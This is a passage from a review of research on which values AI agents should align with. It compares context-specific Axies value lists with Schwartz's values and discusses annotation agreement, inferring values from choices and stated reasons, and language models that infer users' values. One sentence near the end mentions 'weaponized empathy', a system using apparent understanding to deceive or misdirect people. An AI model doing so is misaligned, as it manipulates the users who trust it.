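Spending nine hours on a list for one context is worthwhile only if the list serves an agent better than Schwartz's ten values would. In *What values should an agent align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) made what was, as far as they knew, the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of list. They compared the four Axies lists, two for Covid-19 and two for energy policy, with Schwartz's list in both contexts.

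The results mostly favour the context-specific Axies lists. Two raters judged the values in these lists more useful for policy decisions than Schwartz's. Crowd workers also recognised the Axies values more often in people's opinions and agreed more about where they occurred. But agreement between workers was low with both lists, and the opinions they read came from the same consultations as the Axies lists.

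### The raters and the crowd workers

The two raters, whom the paper calls policy experts, were graduate students with a background in technology and policy. They knew both consultations from earlier projects and had not helped to draw up the lists. They saw all 57 values (47 from Axies and ten from Schwartz) in random order, each with its keywords and defining goal. They rated each value once for Covid-19 and once for energy, using a scale from 1 to 5 to show how far they agreed that knowing citizens' preferences about it would help them make a decision as a policy maker.

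The crowd workers came from Prolific, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Of the 115 who finished, the researchers kept the 72 who passed enough attention checks, one of which asked how distinct a value was from itself. Each worker used only one list. The workers rated how clear its values were and how easily they could tell pairs of them apart. Then they read opinions from one of the consultations and marked each with the values it expressed, if any. The researchers drew 100 opinions at random from each consultation. For each of the three lists for that context, three workers marked every opinion.

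Most of the results take the form of Cliff's delta, which compares every member of one group with every member of another:

delta = (pairs in which the first group's member scores higher − pairs in which it scores lower) / all pairs

Suppose three Axies values score 5, 4 and 3 for usefulness, and two of Schwartz's score 4 and 2. Pairing each Axies value with each Schwartz value gives six pairs. The Axies value scores higher in four, lower in one and the same in one, so delta is (4 − 1)/6, or 0.5. Delta would be 1 if the Axies value scored higher in every pair, and 0 if it scored higher as often as lower. Liscio and colleagues call a delta below 0.147 negligible, below 0.33 small, below 0.474 medium and anything higher large.

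In the table, a positive delta favours the lists made for the context and a negative one favours Schwartz's.

| Measure | Covid-19 lists against Schwartz's | Energy lists against Schwartz's |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to a policy maker | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Clarity | −0.37 (not significant) | −0.74 |
| Ease of telling the values apart | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.21 (not significant) |
| Values marked per opinion | 0.43 | 0.36 |
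| Agreement between workers | 0.43 | 0.39 |

### Usefulness to a policy maker

The gaps between the context-specific values and Schwartz's were widest for usefulness. The delta of 0.92 for energy means that an energy value was rated higher than one of Schwartz's in 96% of pairs, counting ties as half a win. The figure for the Covid-19 values is 83%. Schwartz's values got higher ratings for Covid-19 than for energy, and the researchers suggest this is because the pandemic affected many parts of life, while energy policy is a narrow subject. If so, an agent loses more by relying on general values when the decision is narrower.

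The context-specific values had no such advantage outside their own context. For decisions about energy, the Covid-19 values did about as well as Schwartz's, with a delta of 0.07. For decisions about Covid-19, the energy values did worse than Schwartz's, with a delta of −0.47, though the difference was not statistically significant. An agent with a list made for the wrong context therefore does no better than one with Schwartz's list, and may do worse.

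A few values did carry over. Fairness, equality and distrust, for example, scored above 3 either in both contexts or only in the one they were not made for. Four values scored below 3 in their own context: control, representation, technological innovation and equal opportunities. The researchers think these values were worded too broadly. Control's defining goal is to have and respect rules that stop Covid-19 from spreading, yet the raters scored it below 3 for Covid-19 and above 3 for energy. They may have paid more attention to its name than to its definition.

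The two raters agreed fairly well. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when ratings are identical, was 0.68 at first and rose to 0.74 after they discussed two values on which they had differed widely. Liscio's thesis reports that the final figure was 0.76 for the Axies values but only 0.51 for Schwartz's. Although both raters had studied policy, they disagreed more about whether it would help to know how citizens rank Schwartz's values, such as power or benevolence.

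Ratings from two graduate students are weak evidence about what policy makers need. The significance tests treat each value as one observation, so a low p-value suggests that the same raters would prefer other Axies values too, but it doesn't show whether other raters would. The students had also done a similar rating task, without Schwartz's values, for the 2021 paper on Axies. They did not know which list each value came from, but they had probably seen the Axies values before and could have noticed that the other ten were new.

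### Clear words, used inconsistently

The crowd workers gave Schwartz's values an average of 4.58 out of 5 for clarity. The Covid-19 lists averaged 4.47 and 4.34, and the energy lists 3.95 and 4.29. Most of the Axies values were clear enough, and only one, distrust, averaged below 3. Few people would guess from the name that its goal was that big players such as the government and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems. The researchers suggest that Schwartz's values scored higher because they had been refined for years, while terms such as "energy independence" are unfamiliar to laypeople.

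All the lists contained values that the workers found hard to tell apart. On Schwartz's list, conformity and tradition, which are neighbours on his circle, scored only 1.67 for distinctness, while self-direction and conformity scored the maximum of 5. A better-defined list might reduce the overlap, but the researchers expect some to remain because Schwartz describes values as a continuum.

Workers rated Schwartz's list as clearer, but they did not mark opinions more consistently with it. Those who said they understood its values still marked different opinions with them. An agent should not take a high clarity rating as a sign that people interpret the values the same way.

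### How often workers marked the values

For every list, Liscio's thesis reports how many of the 100 opinions were marked with each value. The table shows the total of those counts and the average agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa. The last column shows the delta for agreement when each Axies list is compared separately with Schwartz's.

| List | Number of values | Total marks | Marks per value | Average kappa | Delta for agreement |
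|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, first group | 11 | 238 | 21.6 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Covid-19, second group | 9 | 172 | 19.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Schwartz, on Covid-19 | 10 | 113 | 11.3 | 0.06 | |
| Energy, first group | 14 | 149 | 10.6 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Energy, second group | 13 | 183 | 14.1 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Schwartz, on energy | 10 | 90 | 9.0 | 0.10 | |

Much of the energy lists' lead in total marks comes from their length, since a longer list gives workers more chances to find a value that fits. The first energy list collected 149 marks and Schwartz's list 90, but the averages per value were closer, at 10.6 and 9.0. Length can't explain the Covid-19 result, because the second group's list had one value fewer than Schwartz's and still collected about 50% more marks.

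The researchers take the higher counts to mean that Axies values are easier to recognise in opinions. That is plausible, but a worker who marked six values on every opinion would also produce a high count, and the council would learn almost nothing from it about how residents differ. Agreement between workers is a better test, because careless marks tend not to match.

### How far workers agreed

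Two workers will often agree by accident, especially about a rare value that both usually leave out. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two workers each mark a value on a tenth of the opinions. If they chose the opinions at random, they would still agree on 82% of all opinions, since 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. If they agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Kappa is 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often.

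The Axies values had an average kappa of 0.18 for Covid-19 and 0.19 for energy, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 for Schwartz's values. If workers mark a particular value on a tenth of opinions, a second worker will mark it on an opinion the first worker marked about 27% of the time when kappa is 0.19, about 19% when kappa is 0.10, and 10% by chance. The Axies values are an improvement, but when an agent relies on one person's label that a value is present, the next person would still usually not mark that value.

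Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that agreement was low for all the lists. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task, particularly for untrained people, and add that workers used some values too rarely for kappa to be meaningful. On their scale, agreement was poor for 26 of the 47 Axies values. The workers applied Schwartz's values in both contexts, which gave 20 results, and 18 of these showed poor agreement. The exceptions were power and hedonism in the energy context, with kappas of 0.23 and 0.20.

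The averages hide large differences within the Axies lists. Landscape preservation and economic security both scored 0.63, economic prosperity 0.53 and mental health 0.51, while sustainability scored 0.03 and distributional justice −0.03. Autonomy, which is on both Covid-19 lists, scored −0.07 and 0.01, both below the 0.06 for Schwartz's self-direction. Fairness scored 0.14 for both Covid-19 and energy. Evidently, people don't apply a general word consistently just because it is on a context-specific list. The Axies lists' advantage comes mostly from a few values with concrete names.

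The results also depended on who made the list. The second group's lists did better than the first group's in both contexts, and the first group's energy list had only a small advantage over Schwartz's. The second group may have been better at naming values, or the difference may have been due to chance, since only ten to fifteen workers used each list. The abstract's claim that Axies values are independent of the people applying the method is too strong, at least for agreement.

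### Agreement about topics

Workers may agree on which opinions express landscape preservation because they can see which ones are about the landscape. That would mean they were recognising a topic rather than a value. For example, a resident might write that the ridge is already ugly, so the town may as well put the turbines there. Her comment is about the landscape, but she has no wish to preserve it. If the workers marked it as expressing landscape preservation, their agreement would be high, and the agent would count her among the people who want to preserve the landscape.

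A later study of the same energy consultation gives some support to this suspicion. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five computer science students to label 50 of the residents' comments by topic and by value, using 20 value categories adapted from Schwartz's theory. The students' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.51 for topics and 0.01 for values. One of the topics was energy independence, which the earlier study had treated as a value. The students' instructions said that their judgements were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives, which may have lowered agreement, but this applied to topics as well as values.

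The study did not include a context-specific value list, so it can't show how much of the Axies advantage comes from topics. Some topics are good evidence of values. Someone who writes at length about hedges and horizons when asked about electricity probably cares about the landscape. Researchers could separate topic from value by giving annotators pairs of opinions on the same topic, only one of which endorses a given value. If annotators marked both opinions as expressing that value, the label would do little to help an agent learn what residents care about.

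People can apply Schwartz's values more consistently than they did in the Dutch experiment. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators read 1,000 short Russian texts about situations and chose the most prominent of the ten values in each. The two annotators assigned to each text chose the same value 62% of the time, for a kappa of 0.58, almost as high as for the best Axies values. But they had a guide with definitions and examples, and had to pick exactly one value. Two language models had also agreed beforehand on a value for each text, so the texts were probably clearer than comments typed into a consultation form. Part of the poor agreement in the Dutch experiment may therefore be due to the opinions and the lack of training rather than to Schwartz's list.

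Results for ordinary writing are closer to the Dutch ones. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people rated social media posts for the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory, and the average rank correlation between their ratings was only 0.20. For eight of the values, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The study suggests that people project their own values onto what they read. Some consensus appeared when the researchers combined ratings from more than three or four people, but only three workers per list marked each Dutch opinion.

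Projection could affect a context-specific list too. A worker who loves open countryside may see landscape preservation in a comment that another worker reads as a complaint about house prices. The Dutch experiment did not measure the workers' own values, so it cannot rule this out.

### Whether two groups find the same values

If two groups read the same opinions and come up with unrelated lists, an agent has no reason to trust either. The researchers compared lists by checking whether workers had marked the same opinions with values from each. They counted an opinion as marked when at least two of the three workers chose the value, and then calculated the Jaccard similarity:

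similarity of *A* and *B* = opinions marked with both / opinions marked with at least one

If 10 opinions are marked with economic prosperity, 8 with economic security, and 6 with both, then 12 are marked with at least one. The similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. It would be 1 if the two sets of opinions were identical and 0 if they shared no opinions.

The researchers found that every value on one group's list overlapped with at least one value on the other group's list for the same context. Some matches were obvious from the names, such as economic prosperity and economic security. A less obvious match was between "planning for rainy days" on the first energy list and "technical reliability" on the second, which are both about coping with supply problems. Fairness on the second list corresponded to two values on the first, equal opportunities and regional benefits.

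This is a lenient standard, because a single shared opinion is enough for an overlap. If workers marked 20 of 100 opinions with one value and a random 20 with another, the two sets would share four opinions on average, a similarity of about 0.11. With nine or more values to compare against, some overlap is almost guaranteed. The researchers ran no significance tests on the matches and say that better-designed experiments should confirm them.

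Overlap also does not show that two values mean the same thing, because conflicting values could overlap if people often discussed them together. For example, someone might write that the shops must reopen even if more people fall ill. Annotators could reasonably mark both safety and economic security, which would raise the measured similarity between the two values even though the writer was weighing one against the other.

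The names and goals on the lists still overlap a good deal, but only the first energy group listed energy independence, and only the second listed a belief in the free market. An agent using just one of these lists could not ask directly about the value missing from it. Running Axies twice and comparing the results would be an easy precaution for an important decision.

### How Schwartz's values map onto the specific ones

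The researchers used the same method to compare the Axies lists with Schwartz's. Self-direction and universalism each overlapped with several Axies values in the energy context, as did security and benevolence in the first Covid-19 list. One would expect this if context-specific values divide a general value into finer parts.

Other general values had almost no counterpart. Achievement and conformity barely overlapped with anything on the Covid-19 lists, and the same was true of stimulation and tradition on the energy lists. Conformity did not overlap with anything on the second energy list. Liscio and colleagues conclude that only the general values relevant to a context correspond clearly to specific ones, and they recommend testing this in more contexts.

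The overlaps were weak, and unreliable marks may be part of the reason. The second Covid-19 list includes a value called conformity, defined as complying with the authorities' guidelines and rules. Schwartz's conformity also involves obeying rules, yet the two hardly overlapped. Agreement between workers, measured by kappa, was −0.02 for one and −0.06 for the other. When people apply both values almost at random, their marks can't be used to tell whether the values are related. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't conclude from a low similarity that tradition plays no part in energy policy. Residents may have appealed to it in terms that the workers did not recognise.

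*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a more recent study, uses a simpler mapping. Participants selected and ranked the values that mattered in particular situations, and a language model then assigned each one to exactly one of Schwartz's ten general values. A participant's first-ranked value scores 2 and the others score 1. If several belong to the same general value, only the highest score counts. This lets researchers compare the order of someone's priorities in a situation with their answers to a general questionnaire.

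This simplicity can hide conflicts between specific values. Suppose a resident ranks landscape preservation first and equal opportunities second, and the model assigns both to universalism. Her universalism score is 2, the same as if she had never mentioned equal opportunities. If a plan protects the view by putting all the turbines beside the poorest district, her two values conflict, but her general profile will not show it. The overlaps in the Dutch data are weak, but they at least allow one specific value to be connected with several general ones.

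### Whether the test was fair to Schwartz's list

The Axies lists had an advantage because their makers, unlike Schwartz, had read opinions from the same consultations as the test opinions. They took some keywords from what people had written. The keywords for landscape preservation included "billiard towel with holes", and those for belonging to a group included Zoom and Skype. The workers saw these keywords when they rated clarity, and could have used them to match words in the opinions.

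Whether this is unfair depends on the agent's task. If a council wants help with 3,000 comments it has already collected, a list made from those comments is what it needs, and the experiment is a reasonable test. If it hopes to reuse the list next year or lend it to a neighbouring town, the experiment gives little guidance. To test such reuse, researchers would have to try the Súdwest-Fryslân lists on another municipality's energy consultation, with annotators who had never seen the original opinions.

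The two sets of crowd workers may also have differed. The paper's conclusion says that "the same laypeople" marked Axies values more often and agreed more about them, but each worker had only one list. The 2021 paper by Liscio and colleagues had already employed 52 workers, the same number as used the Axies lists, so the 20 who used Schwartz's must have joined later, for the extended study. If the later recruits were less careful, or less interested in Covid-19 by then, part of the difference in results would be due to the workers rather than the lists. The attention checks make a large difference in care less likely, but randomly assigning workers to the two kinds of list in a single round would have been a better safeguard.

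Liscio and colleagues mention several further limits. The people who drew up the lists, like the two raters, were highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands. Most of the crowd workers lived in Europe. The experiment covered only two contexts, and the results differed somewhat between them. Schwartz's list was the only general one compared with Axies, so a general model with a separate value for beauty might have done better on the landscape. There appears to be no published replication with other people or topics.

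For an agent, the most important gap is that nobody asked the residents whether the workers had understood them, so three workers could agree about an opinion and all be wrong. The experiment also did not build an agent or predict anyone's behaviour, so the evidence that the lists are useful comes from what two students thought would help them.

Participants had chosen between policies before explaining their choices, so the researchers could have run a harder test by checking whether the values marked in a resident's explanation helped predict her other choices. If landscape preservation predicted those choices better than universalism, that would be stronger evidence for context-specific values than any of the ratings. It would also be evidence about the residents themselves, whereas the workers' marks are only evidence of how outsiders interpreted them.

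## Inferring values from what people say and choose

An agent cannot observe people's values directly, so it has to infer them from what people do and what they say about it. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio et al., 2023) divides this work into three steps: identifying the relevant values, estimating each person's priorities, and combining these into priorities for the group. An error at one step carries over into the next, and Liscio and colleagues say that researchers have hardly explored the connections between the steps.

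### Visits to nursing homes

The Dutch consultation on relaxing Covid-19 measures shows how each step can go wrong. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, report that nearly 30,000 people took part and that they disagreed about one of the eight options, letting nursing and care homes admit visitors again. Participants saw each option's effects, including deaths, lasting injuries and lost income, and could recommend any combination that raised pressure on the health care system by no more than 50%.

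The agent may identify the wrong values because the opinions came from the wrong people. Of those who recommended allowing visits, 71% expected no effect on their own lives. The people most affected had little say. *Moral lessons from residents, close relatives and volunteers*, a study based on 30 interviews and a group discussion, reports that safety took priority and that residents and relatives had no part in the policy decisions. It concludes that sharing power responsively starts with clear and trustworthy information. Neither of the Axies lists for the pandemic includes being properly informed, perhaps because the consultation asked which restrictions to lift, so participants had no reason to write about how the homes explained them.

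Suppose the list is complete and the agent has to estimate the priorities of one participant, whom Liscio and colleagues call Amber. She recommended allowing visits, which could mean that she puts family contact above safety, that she believed masks would keep the residents safe, or that she was thinking mainly of overworked nurses who would welcome relatives' help. If she had left visits out, her priorities would be no clearer, since she might have already reached the limit on pressure on hospitals by reopening shops and hairdressers.

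Combining the priorities requires a choice about fairness. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* describes an earlier method in which the designer makes this choice by setting a number, *p*. In the simplest case, with a single weight *w* for each person, the method looks for the group weight *x* that makes this distance as small as possible:

distance = (|*x* − *w*₁|^*p* + |*x* − *w*₂|^*p* + … + |*x* − *w*ₙ|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

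Suppose five people divide a weight of 1 between safety and contact. Four give safety 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and Amber gives it 0.1. In the utilitarian setting, where *p* = 1, the group's weight for safety is the median, 0.8, the same as it would be without Amber. In the egalitarian setting, where *p* approaches infinity, it becomes the midpoint between the two extremes, 0.5, a weight none of the five chose. The egalitarian setting protects minorities but also rewards exaggeration. If Amber's true weight were 0.6 and she claimed 0.1, she would lower the egalitarian result from 0.75 to 0.5 and leave the utilitarian one unchanged. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can have this kind of effect.

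In one example, Amber's estimated priorities differ noticeably from the group's, and her agent tries to find out why. The list of values may lack one she cares about, or the agent may have misread her behaviour. She may also dispute that the group's priorities are so different from hers, in which case the agent should re-examine how it combined them. This check is sensible, but it starts only when someone looks unusual, so it would miss an error that made Amber look like everyone else.

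Even if all three steps succeed, the agent still needs a grounding for each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that value inference does not supply this. For instance, the agent has to learn whether half an hour on either side of a window counts as contact.

### Why a choice doesn't reveal a priority

Mouter and his colleagues used people's recommendations to estimate how much each consequence mattered to them. They found that preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 was as attractive as preventing 168 among people over 70. Participants might have weighed the deaths this way because they considered the years of life lost, thought of parents with young children, or simply cared less about old people. A government might accept the first reason but refuse to act on the last.

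The number of permanent mental injuries an option would prevent had no detectable effect on people's choices. An agent that looked only at the choices might conclude that mental health mattered little to them. Yet some participants wrote about loneliness, and one of the Axies groups put mental health on its list. The statistical model had a separate term for whatever made an option attractive apart from the consequences shown, and that term may have included concern about loneliness.

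Another option would have allowed social contact between close relatives from different households. Of those who recommended it, 69% expected no effect on their own lives, for different reasons. One had no family but thought that others must be longing to hold theirs. Many others said they were already breaking the rule against such contact.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general argument in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. What a person does depends on both what she wants and how she turns her wants into choices, and an observer who knows neither cannot work out both from what she does. Each row of this table would explain Amber's recommendation.

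| What Amber wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Contact above safety | She picks the plan that best serves what she wants |
| Safety above contact | She picks the plan that worst serves what she wants |
| Neither | She picks whatever her neighbour picked |

Observing more of Amber's choices cannot rule out the second explanation, because someone who always picks the worst plan by one ranking always picks the best by the reverse ranking. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since "she does the opposite of what she wants" is hardly more complicated than "she does what she wants".

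Amber's choices don't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it is. People reject it because they assume that others mostly pursue what they want. Mouter and his colleagues make a strong version of this assumption, that each participant chose the combination that satisfied her most. This is a reasonable starting point, but it treats every mistake as a preference. If Amber puts safety first but overlooked the estimate of extra deaths, the model will record that she was willing to accept them.

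An agent can test for particular mistakes like this one, for instance by displaying the deaths more prominently and seeing whether people choose differently. But it still needs an account of how people choose, which it can't get from the choices themselves. Choices are also hard to interpret because, as *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out, one act may reflect several values at once and people can hold values with opposed motivations. Amber may care equally about safety and contact, and may have recommended visits with misgivings.

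### When choices and reasons disagree

The reasons people give for their choices are further evidence of their values, but the reasons and choices sometimes conflict. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 study of what an agent should do when this happens. It uses data from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, where 1,376 participants each had 100 points to divide among six policies. Of these, 876 explained at least one of their choices, giving 3,229 reasons in total. Four annotators had labelled the reasons with 18 values, and the researchers kept the five most common.

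To estimate priorities from choices alone, they first decided which values were relevant to which policies. A value counted as relevant to a policy if annotators had found it in at least 20 of the reasons people gave for that policy. Each resident's score for a value was then the total number of points she had given to the policies for which it was relevant:

score of value *v* = sum of the points given to all policies for which *v* is relevant

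Suppose a resident gives 10 points to the municipality taking the lead, 20 to residents organising things themselves, 30 to leaving it to the market, 20 to large-scale generation in a few places, none to energy storage, and 20 to becoming a major energy supplier. The third column of the table shows her scores. The last column shows the result when the agent also considers her reasons.

| Value | Policies for which it is relevant | Score from choices | Score after her reasons |
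|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | All six | 100 | 60 |
| Cooperation | Municipality, residents, market, major supplier | 80 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | All except the market | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | Municipality, residents, market | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | Municipality, residents, storage | 30 | 30 |

In this example, she explains only her points for large-scale generation and for becoming a major supplier, and both times she mentions only nature and landscape. Her choices had placed cost-effectiveness and cooperation above nature and landscape. The agent therefore stops counting those two values for the policies she explained. Cost-effectiveness loses 40 points, cooperation loses 20, and nature and landscape moves from third place to first.

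The researchers also tried using reasons only to break ties, and they tried another method for cases where someone's reasons for different policies conflict. If a resident supports one policy for the sake of leadership and another for the sake of self-determination, this method stops counting leadership toward the second policy and self-determination toward the first. Applying all three corrections in sequence gave the best results.

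They justify prioritizing reasons by citing the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. So if a resident deliberated about her values before choosing, those values should appear in her explanation.

To test the methods, two people who knew the consultation read residents' choices and reasons and judged which of two values each resident put first. Of the 269 pairs they both judged, they agreed on 122 (45%). On those 122 pairs, the method that combined choices and reasons matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. It did only slightly better than the method that used reasons alone.

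However, the choice-only method was a weak baseline. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it came first or tied for first no matter how a resident divided her points. The improvement would probably have been smaller against a method in which choices could change the rank of cost-effectiveness. The pairs were also harder than average, because the researchers took them from rankings on which the methods disagreed. Nobody asked the residents which ranking was right, and the evaluators, who saw only the choices and the reasons, may have trusted the reasons simply because they were easier to interpret.

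The two sources gave very different results for the population. On average, leadership ranked first when values were inferred from residents' reasons, but at the bottom with self-determination when they were inferred from choices. About three quarters of the reasons that mentioned leadership supported the same policy, which was for the municipality to take the lead. Many of those residents may just have been restating the policy, which would tell the agent little about why they wanted it.

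The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Liscio and colleagues cite, argues that moral choices come from intuition, not deliberation, which raises a more basic objection to trusting the reasons people give. If he is right, a resident may choose first and look for a presentable reason afterwards. Someone who opposes turbines because of the price of her house may write about the view. The researchers reply that they are concerned with valuing as a deliberative process that can support and legitimise participation, not with how individuals make moral decisions. That is a good reason for a council to take explanations seriously, but it doesn't make them accurate accounts of why people chose as they did.

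Liscio and colleagues also proposed that the agent question the residents whose choices and reasons disagree most. They measured disagreement by comparing the ranking of values from a resident's choices with the ranking from her reasons, adding 2 for every pair of values in opposite order and 1 for every pair tied in only one ranking. With five values, the distance can be at most 20, and a random ranking would be 10 away on average. The actual average was 8, so the rankings from residents' reasons were, on average, only slightly closer to those from their choices than random rankings would be.

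Some of that distance arose because some residents wrote little. A resident who gives one short reason mentions one value or none, which leaves the other values tied. When the researchers simulated the questioning with the existing annotations, their strategy tended to select people who had written little, and it worked no better than selecting people at random. An agent would probably learn more by asking these residents to elaborate than by asking whether it had labelled their few words correctly.

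### Classifying values in text

An agent with thousands of comments needs software to label the values in them. Early programs counted words from a list for each value. Later ones are classifiers trained on texts that people have labelled. In 2023, teams in the ValueEval competition trained such classifiers to find values, mostly based on Schwartz's, in short arguments.

Researchers often score classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the labels assigned that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that the classifier finds):

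F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier that Liscio and colleagues trained on the Dutch energy reasons had an F1 score of 0.64. Precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.64 if, for example, people found a value in 100 reasons and a classifier also assigned it to 100 reasons, 64 of them correctly. Classifiers trained on an English translation scored 0.65, so translation did not appear to reduce performance by this measure.

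Labelling errors had a fairly small effect on the rankings. Using the classifier's labels instead of the annotators' moved a resident's ranking by an average of 1.88 on the same scale of 0 to 20, equivalent to reversing about one pair of values in ten. Rankings from choices and from reasons were much further apart, with an average distance of 8. The comparison favours the classifier, because it had learned from the same reasons it was labelling. Still, it suggests that trusting reasons over choices can change a resident's estimated priorities more than a better classifier would.

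A classifier may also fail when the subject changes. For example, the Dutch word *isolatie* means both isolation and insulation. A classifier trained on comments about the pandemic might learn to connect the word with loneliness, and then label a request for home insulation as a concern for mental health.

In his thesis, Liscio reports tests of whether a language model trained to recognise general moral values in tweets about one subject can also recognise them in tweets about another. The researchers used tweets about seven subjects, which people had labelled with these values, and tested every combination of training subject and new subject. They compared four kinds of training, including one in which the model also learned from a few examples on the new subject. The models could recognise values in tweets on subjects they had not trained on, but they made more errors.

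A second method, called Tomea, compares how a classifier represents the same value in different contexts, so that researchers can see where the language differs. Liscio concludes that mistakes on new subjects are infrequent but can be critical. An average score may therefore hide a serious failure. For example, a classifier that labels 95 comments correctly but mislabels all five from nursing-home residents would score well, yet it would mislead the council about what matters to those residents.

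If people express the same value differently when they talk about energy and when they talk about policing, someone has to label examples from each subject, so general values may save the council less work than it hoped.

### What language models infer from conversation

Weeks of conversation give a chatbot much more evidence of someone's values than a single comment does. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied 20 people from diverse cultural backgrounds who messaged a chatbot for a month, with an average of 159 exchanges each. A language model then described what mattered to them, tried to answer questions as they would, and explained its conclusions. It also predicted their answers to a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 values.

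The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well overall, but the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. This may be because people tell a chatbot about their plans and decisions but seldom mention customs they take for granted. Participants also complained that the model gave too much weight to passing remarks, missed cultural nuances and relied on stereotypes.

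In one published explanation, the model concluded that a participant had not voted in a recent election, partly because they had complained about being bored at work on election day. The conclusion may have been right, but the complaint hardly supports it. If an agent then inferred that its user cared little about democracy, that inference would be based on a guess.

After a two-hour interview, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This is weak evidence that the AI had understood their own values, because a fluent explanation that quotes someone's messages may persuade them even if its conclusion is wrong. Yun and colleagues also warn about what they call "weaponized empathy", a design in which a system uses its apparent understanding to deceive or misdirect people. A harder test would be to show participants several people's profiles without names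 and ask them to pick out their own.

### Separating a value from its usual companion

Other research tests whether a model has identified the value itself or only something that usually accompanies it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who keeps choosing doctors who explain treatments at length, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that recognised how much she values having a say in her treatment would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that noticed only the specialty might steer her away from a surgeon who would suit her.

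Their method first links a value with a superficial feature and then separates them. The model sees examples in which a user always prefers an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. Either feature would explain all these preferences. Then the model has to predict whether the user will choose an informal option that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The *deep value generalization rate* is the share of such predictions that follow the value:

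rate = predictions that follow the value / all test predictions

A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the style would score 0, and one that guessed at random would score about 0.5. The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value raised their scores somewhat, but not to chance level.

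Six of the 11 values were moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and making amends, and the other five were Schwartz values that concern relations with others. The researchers had crowd workers check that the superficial features were in fact superficial. For the 20 features the researchers kept, the workers classified features and values correctly about 90% of the time, not counting answers at the midpoint of the scale.

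The models may have understood the values despite their low scores. Both features predicted the user's preferences perfectly, so nothing in the examples ruled out style as the explanation. The researchers assume that a person's moral values predict her future choices better than her taste in language does, which is plausible when the stakes are high. But someone may want formal replies and have no view on the conflict between justice and avoiding harm. Formality is also visible in every sentence of a reply, whereas a model has to work out which value the reply serves.

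The result is still a reason for caution when an agent learns values from a record of choices. Such records mix values with habits, prices and styles, and the tested models tended to pick up the style. The experiment was also easier than real life in one respect, because its imaginary users were perfectly consistent. In this case, one extra example that separates the two features would fix the problem, and an agent can often get one by asking.

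### Evidence from concrete situations

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* uses a dataset called Re³Culture to argue for asking people about their values. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed over 1,400 value questionnaires and answered more than 6,000 questions about concrete situations, such as dilemmas involving family or work. They also ranked the values that mattered in each situation.

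Participants' general questionnaire profiles only weakly matched their priorities in particular situations, which could reverse from one topic to another. This agrees with the earlier studies of students and adolescents and extends their findings from roles, such as pupil or family member, to specific problems. Within one community and topic, people's priorities varied less between situations, which suggests that an agent could reuse some answers in related contexts. For the town, an agent might ask about energy once, rather than for every turbine, and ask about schools separately.

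The choice of situations may exaggerate how poorly general profiles do. Language models first screened the questions, keeping those where a change in someone's value priorities could plausibly change the answer. Participants then kept only questions they considered realistic, important and distinctive of their culture. Values matter most in such situations, but a general ranking is also most likely to need interpretation there.

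The study also warns against inferring values from which of two chatbot replies someone prefers. They may like a reply because it is accurate or fluent, and an ideal reply can be compatible with several values. Participants' stated priorities were consistent with how they answered the same questions. That is encouraging, though people who have just ranked their values have a reason to write an answer that fits the ranking.

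### What asking people would fix

Asking directly helps most when the agent is choosing between a few explanations. If Amber recommended visits, the agent could ask whether she would still recommend them if residents could see their families every day through a window. If she says a window would be enough, she probably cares less about touch than about residents seeing a familiar face. If she says residents should decide for themselves, the agent learns that it was wrong to consider only safety and contact.

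Liscio and colleagues think that questionnaires about values in general often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers, and they recommend asking people what led them to a particular choice. They also want agents to help people reflect on their values and discuss them with others, since people may not be aware of their own priorities.

Reflection can change the priorities the agent is trying to measure. The change may be an improvement, but an agent that shows Amber a polished profile and asks whether it is correct may be persuading her more than learning from her. It could reduce this risk by asking for her view before showing its own. Researchers could also show some people a deliberately wrong label and count how many object. If few do, people's agreement with the agent's actual labels is weak evidence that those labels are right.

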